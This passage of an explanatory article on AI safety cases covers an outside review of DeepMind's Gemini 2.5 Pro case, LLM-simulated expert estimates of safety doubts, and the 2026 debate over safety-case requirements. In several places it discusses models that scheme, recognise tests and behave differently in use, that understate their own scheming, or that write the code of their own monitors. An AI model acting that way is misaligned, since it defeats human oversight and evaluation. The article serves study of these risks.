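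DeepMind mainly tested the model alone, but employees would use it with other software that gives it memory, tools and access to company systems. The reviewers' diagram of such a system has eleven components, and DeepMind's tests covered only one. A model that seems unaware of its situation in a single session might learn much more about it if it can remember earlier sessions. The picture of a model that receives a prompt and returns an answer was therefore not "true enough" for the decision.

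The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the abilities DeepMind had measured. In their view, the tests only weakly supported the claim that matters for safety, which is that the model lacked these abilities in real use.

The reviewers did not give a confidence figure for the whole case. They thought such a figure was most useful once an argument was sound and its doubts had been dealt with, and that this case had not reached that stage. They also avoided numbers when weighing the tests, because the necessary probabilities would have been very subjective and the tests overlapped.

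Some researchers have concluded that tests of behaviour cannot, by themselves, provide enough assurance for a decision with very high stakes. As with aircraft, no feasible amount of testing could show that severe failures are rare enough. Tests can support weaker claims, but only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. This is a reasonable assumption about a brake, which cannot recognise a test, but people worried about scheming doubt that it holds for AI systems.

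The review did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme or would have caused severe harm, and it came too late to affect the model's deployment. DeepMind had expected its safety case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months, and the reviewers published their findings almost a year after the case came out. Regulators who want outside review to influence decisions would need reviewers to start earlier and have much better access to the developer.

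### Asking language models how serious the doubts are

Several of these judgements depended on experts, who often disagree. In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues tried to make such estimates easier to repeat by replacing the experts with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own.

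They created 50 simulated experts by giving the model different roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each gave a probability, and the process continued for up to five rounds or until the answers were close together. The final estimate gave more weight to experts whose answers had changed less between rounds. Barrett and colleagues ran the whole process ten times for each of eight doubts about the cyberattack template:

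| Doubt | Average estimate | Standard deviation across ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the tests | 73% | 4 points |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 points |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 points |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 points |
| Developers have incentives not to shut the model down | 67% | 6 points |
| Evaluators under pressure may bias the tasks | 66% | 4 points |
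| Developers have limited visibility of how others enhance the model | 62% | 7 points |
| Models scheme and get around fine-tuning | 19% | 5 points |

Taken literally, these estimates leave at most a 27% chance that none of the doubts is justified, because there is a 73% chance that the first one is. Barrett and colleagues expected developers to remove or reduce most of the doubts with further work, so the figures apply to an unfinished template rather than a real model.

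The small differences between runs show that the method is repeatable, but that does not make it accurate. All 50 experts were the same model, so they could easily share the same mistakes.

Averaging reduces only the errors that differ from one expert to another. Suppose each expert's answer has a random error of about 20 percentage points, and all the answers are also 20 points too low. If the random errors are independent, averaging 50 answers reduces the random error to about 3 points (20 divided by the square root of 50). The result is still about 20 points too low, and running the process ten times will not reveal this. Letting the experts see one another's answers can make them agree more closely without making them more accurate. Giving more weight to experts who rarely change their minds doesn't solve the problem either, because an expert can be consistently wrong.

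Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions about real events from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities were better calibrated than those of the website's users, meaning they were closer to how often the events happened. This was despite the users being able to take later news into account. The simulated experts also tended to disagree more on questions that the method got wrong, though the evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.053). Agreement among the experts may therefore be a weak sign of accuracy.

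Good calibration on those questions is encouraging, but it does not show that the method can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40% of the events happened, a forecaster who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated and almost useless. The doubts in the table are also much harder to check than the Metaculus questions. "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" has no deadline and states only a possibility, which few people would deny. A better test would use specific doubts about real safety cases, record the estimates, and check them after somebody has investigated.

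A scheming model would have a reason to give a low estimate for scheming, so its answer would be poor evidence that models do not scheme. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o-mini lowered its estimate for this reason, but a more capable model might.

### The debate in late 2026

By September 2026, some AI companies were calling for safety cases to be written before a model had finished training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for doing well. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It says that complexity emerging at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Training also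 makes inability arguments harder, because the developer has to consider abilities that the model may not have yet.

Austin Long, a doctoral student in the safety research group at York, argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026) that using safety engineering methods on advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific questions. These questions belong to agent foundations, the study of what agents are and how they reason. Long sees the difficulty at the first step, when safety engineers draw a boundary between the system and its environment. If they draw it too narrowly, they overlook risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to deal with risks they cannot control.

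The review of DeepMind's case offers some support for this. Part of the problem was that DeepMind had not said which software and people belonged to the system, and a developer can correct that. But the reviewers also pointed out that an AI model may write code for the programs that later monitor AI. The monitor is then both a safeguard and a product of the technology it is supposed to check. Engineers can include it within the system's boundary, but they still have to decide whether it provides independent evidence. Long's argument shows only that this may take new science as well as careful engineering, not that it is impossible.

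Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a stronger objection in response to proposals that auditors should be able to halt an AI company's work until it convinces them that its model is safe. According to Westover, nobody knows, "even in theory", how to make a compelling case for a model that is capable enough to be dangerous. Inability arguments cannot help with such a model because, by definition, it is able to cause harm.

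If Westover is right, the effect of requiring safety cases depends on how strict the auditors are. Strict auditors would reject every dangerously capable model, so the requirement would work as a ban. Westover instead expects commercial pressure and unclear standards to let companies continue as before, but with a stamp of approval. Besides the danger from deployment, someone could steal a model or the methods for building it. Westover would rather restrict AI research now, for example by making companies wait six months before using new models for that research, and develop a proper science of risk assessment in the meantime.

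*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* offers a partial reply to the claim that nobody knows how to do this even in theory. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), the idea is to train AI systems by having them argue against each other in front of a judge, so that honesty becomes the best strategy. The safety case then needs four claims to be true:

- The system has become good at the debate game.
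- Doing well in the game means that the system is mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest during deployment, partly because training continues.
- The deployment can tolerate some errors.

The sketch shows what a compelling argument might look like, but the argument works only if researchers solve several open problems. Westover could fairly answer that an argument missing essential parts is not yet a safety case. The fourth claim also limits where a developer could use the argument, because occasional mistakes might be safe in a system that helps with research, but a single wrong action could be unacceptable in one that controls a power grid.

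Other supporters value safety cases even when their conclusions are unconvincing. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, the researcher Joshua Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. Clymer's example is a problem that is too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a developer who tests 1,000 conversations will miss it about 90% of the time. With a million conversations a day, users would run into it about 100 times daily.

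The outside review supports Clymer's point, since a few people working part-time found serious gaps in a published case. But those reviewers had no commercial interest in approving the model and no deadline for its release. Their work shows that critics can learn a lot from a safety case, but it doesn't show that a company or its auditors would stop the release of a profitable model because of what they learned from one.

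OpenAI and Westover disagree mainly about how to respond to the evidence. Neither says that developers can currently write a safety case for frontier AI as rigorous as those in aviation. OpenAI wants developers to work towards that standard while they continue training, with documentation as a condition. Westover thinks governments should slow development before anyone can meet it.

### How much confidence AI rules require

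A developer also needs to know how much confidence is enough. Standards for cars and aircraft software link the level of risk to the amount of assurance work required, but Barrett and colleagues found no equivalent for frontier AI in early 2025. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had suggested that governments consider using safety cases to assess whether companies were complying with future rules. Assessors could do this consistently only if the rules specified how convincing a case had to be.

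Some rules define how much harm is too much. The reviewers of DeepMind's case cite New York's RAISE Act, which they say counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or severely injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A developer can use that definition to write a precise top-level claim, but it does not specify how confident an assessor must be to accept the claim, such as 90% or 99.9%.

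Company commitments can leave the same gap. Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels" and alert thresholds meant to warn the company before a model reaches them. These describe what a model can do, but not how confident the company must be that a model cannot do it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Publishing a framework lets outsiders see how a company judges risk, but does not by itself settle how much doubt is acceptable.

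More recently, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to show adequate safeguards before their models exceed a series of agreed limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the exact limit or what a developer would have to do to pass the check.

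A regulator could calculate the confidence it requires from the risk it will tolerate. Suppose it accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe incident in a year, and the risk is negligible if the safety case is correct. If the chance of an incident is 1 in 100 when the case is wrong, the developer needs 99% confidence in the case. If that chance is 1 in 10, the developer needs 99.9%. Barrett and colleagues thought even 95% would be extremely hard to reach for one small fragment of the cyberattack case.

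The calculation requires an estimate of how dangerous the system would be if the safety case were wrong. Engineers can limit that danger for the delivery robot by keeping it light and slow. For a frontier model with access to important computer systems, they would have to estimate the damage it could do with abilities that their tests had failed to detect.
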